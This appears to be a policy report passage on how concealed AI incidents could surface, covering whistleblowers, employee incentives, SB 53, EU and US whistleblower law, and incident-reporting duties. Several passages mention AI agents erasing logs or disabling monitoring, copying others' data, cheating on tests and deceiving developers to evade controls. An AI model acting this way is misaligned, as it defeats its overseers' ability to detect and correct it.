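Satellite images of data centers reveal very little about the work inside. They cannot show the chips or what they are computing, and Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is renting a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that changes in power draw might show whether chips are developing a model or running one for users. That could help identify a secret training project, but it would not show whether the model had deceived its developers or failed a safety test.

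Information about a secret programme's purpose would therefore probably have to come from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes anonymous channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and sting operations to catch scientists willing to join a banned project.

### How many people would know

No developer publishes how many employees learn of a typical incident. At least four people knew enough about OpenAI's internal dispute over investigating the wiki to describe it to Reuters. Only a security team and a few executives might know of a theft of weights, and only the testers and their managers might know of a suppressed test result. Smaller secret computing sites are harder for outsiders to detect, and they have fewer staff who could disclose them.

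As developers hand more work to AI agents, there may be fewer human witnesses, which would make a leak less likely. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a report suggesting that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's development work. If agents run an experiment and other agents check the results, perhaps nobody will read the part where something went wrong. When Anthropic searched for further intrusions, for example, it relied on Claude to review flagged transcripts.

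Agents keep better records than people. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now covers 44 cases, and no agent in them effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44. However, an agent that had successfully erased its logs would probably not appear in the catalogue. The developer also controls the records, so the public cannot use even a complete transcript until somebody releases it.

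### Contracts, shares and loyalty

An employee who knows about an incident may have a lot to lose by revealing it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

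Owning shares in the company also discourages staff from disclosing problems, even if they have signed no unusual agreement, because a scandal could reduce the value of their savings. Loyalty may matter as much, though its effect is hard to measure. Many people who work on safety believe their employer is more careful than its competitors, and may fear that a disclosure would help a worse company.

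Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that such a dismissal discourages other employees whatever the reason.

AI staff sometimes speak publicly about danger in general. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that news of a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that month, with a warning that AI could threaten human existence, spread widely online. Revealing a particular hidden incident is riskier, because it usually involves confidential documents, and suspicion falls on the few people who had access to them. In a secret government programme, it can also be a crime.

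No sound survey appears to have measured how many employees of AI developers would disclose a serious harm. Even a sound survey might not predict what they would do, since the Dutch experiment on whistleblowing suggests that people greatly overestimate their willingness to object.

### Legal protection in late 2026

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects any employee of a leading AI developer who reports a suspected violation of the act, including a failure to report a serious incident. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents are also protected when they report dangers that break no law. Courts may have to decide which jobs this includes. The act does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous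 behaviour.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an engineer discovered that an agent had copied a few hundred records from a stranger's database, the incident would probably fall far short of this threshold. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but only with reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken a law.

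SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent these safety staff from making protected disclosures. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, employees may make these disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people within the company who have authority over them or can deal with the problem. The list does not include journalists, so an AI employee who sent information to the press, as Buxtun and Jiang both did, could not rely on the act.

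The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue for damages. The act offers no reward for disclosure, even though rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose corporate fraud more than legal protection did.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former staff. It can also cover disclosures to the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, which oversees the most capable models for the European Commission, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive does not override national rules on classified information, so it would do little to help someone in a secret state programme.

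The United States had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "substantial and specific" dangers, but only by government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection to AI staff in private companies. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That version would also protect contractors.

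China has no general whistleblower statute. Its Work Safety Law lets people report hazards to the authorities and provides for rewards, but disclosing state secrets is a crime, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. Jiang Yanyong was put under surveillance after he revealed Beijing's SARS figures, which gives staff at Chinese developers reason to fear going to the press.

### What developers have to report

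Developers must report some incidents even if no employee speaks out, though the public may never see the reports. California's SB 53 requires them to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

California's AI safety law only partly covers theft of model weights. Late amendments removed the duty to report stolen code unless physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The definition that LawAI quotes also includes damage to or loss of property. Under either version, a developer could argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet caused harm.

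Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to officials rather than the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

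The European deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and California's run from when it is discovered. A company that doesn't review its logs can therefore go months without having anything to report. Anthropic did not discover its January intrusion until August.

The German wiki exposed a disagreement about misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. OpenAI treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning that its agents had not behaved as it intended, and handled only the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. OpenAI complained that the industry had no reporting standard. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the European code, but conceded that a disused wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, which studies AI models' behaviour, said AI should meet the same standards as other high-risk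 scientific research.

The best argument for reporting harmless cases comes from aviation, where reports of near misses help prevent crashes. An agent that evades its developer's controls to cheat on a test might later use the same methods for something worse. But a duty to report all misbehaviour could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases, given that one research team found 698 possible incidents on a single website in five months.

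As a partial compromise, California counts a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether a case meets these conditions, using evidence that only it has.

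Regulators can also demand internal records. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that month for documents about recent security incidents. A subpoena can produce the emails that prove what managers knew, but a regulator needs some reason to ask for them, and an incident that has left no outside trace is unlikely to provide one.

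Auditors with regular access could inspect AI developers without already suspecting a problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. California has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. These auditors and monitors could discover harms that only staff can see now. But SB 53 does not protect contractors, so an auditor whose client refused to publish a finding would have less protection under the act than the client's employees.
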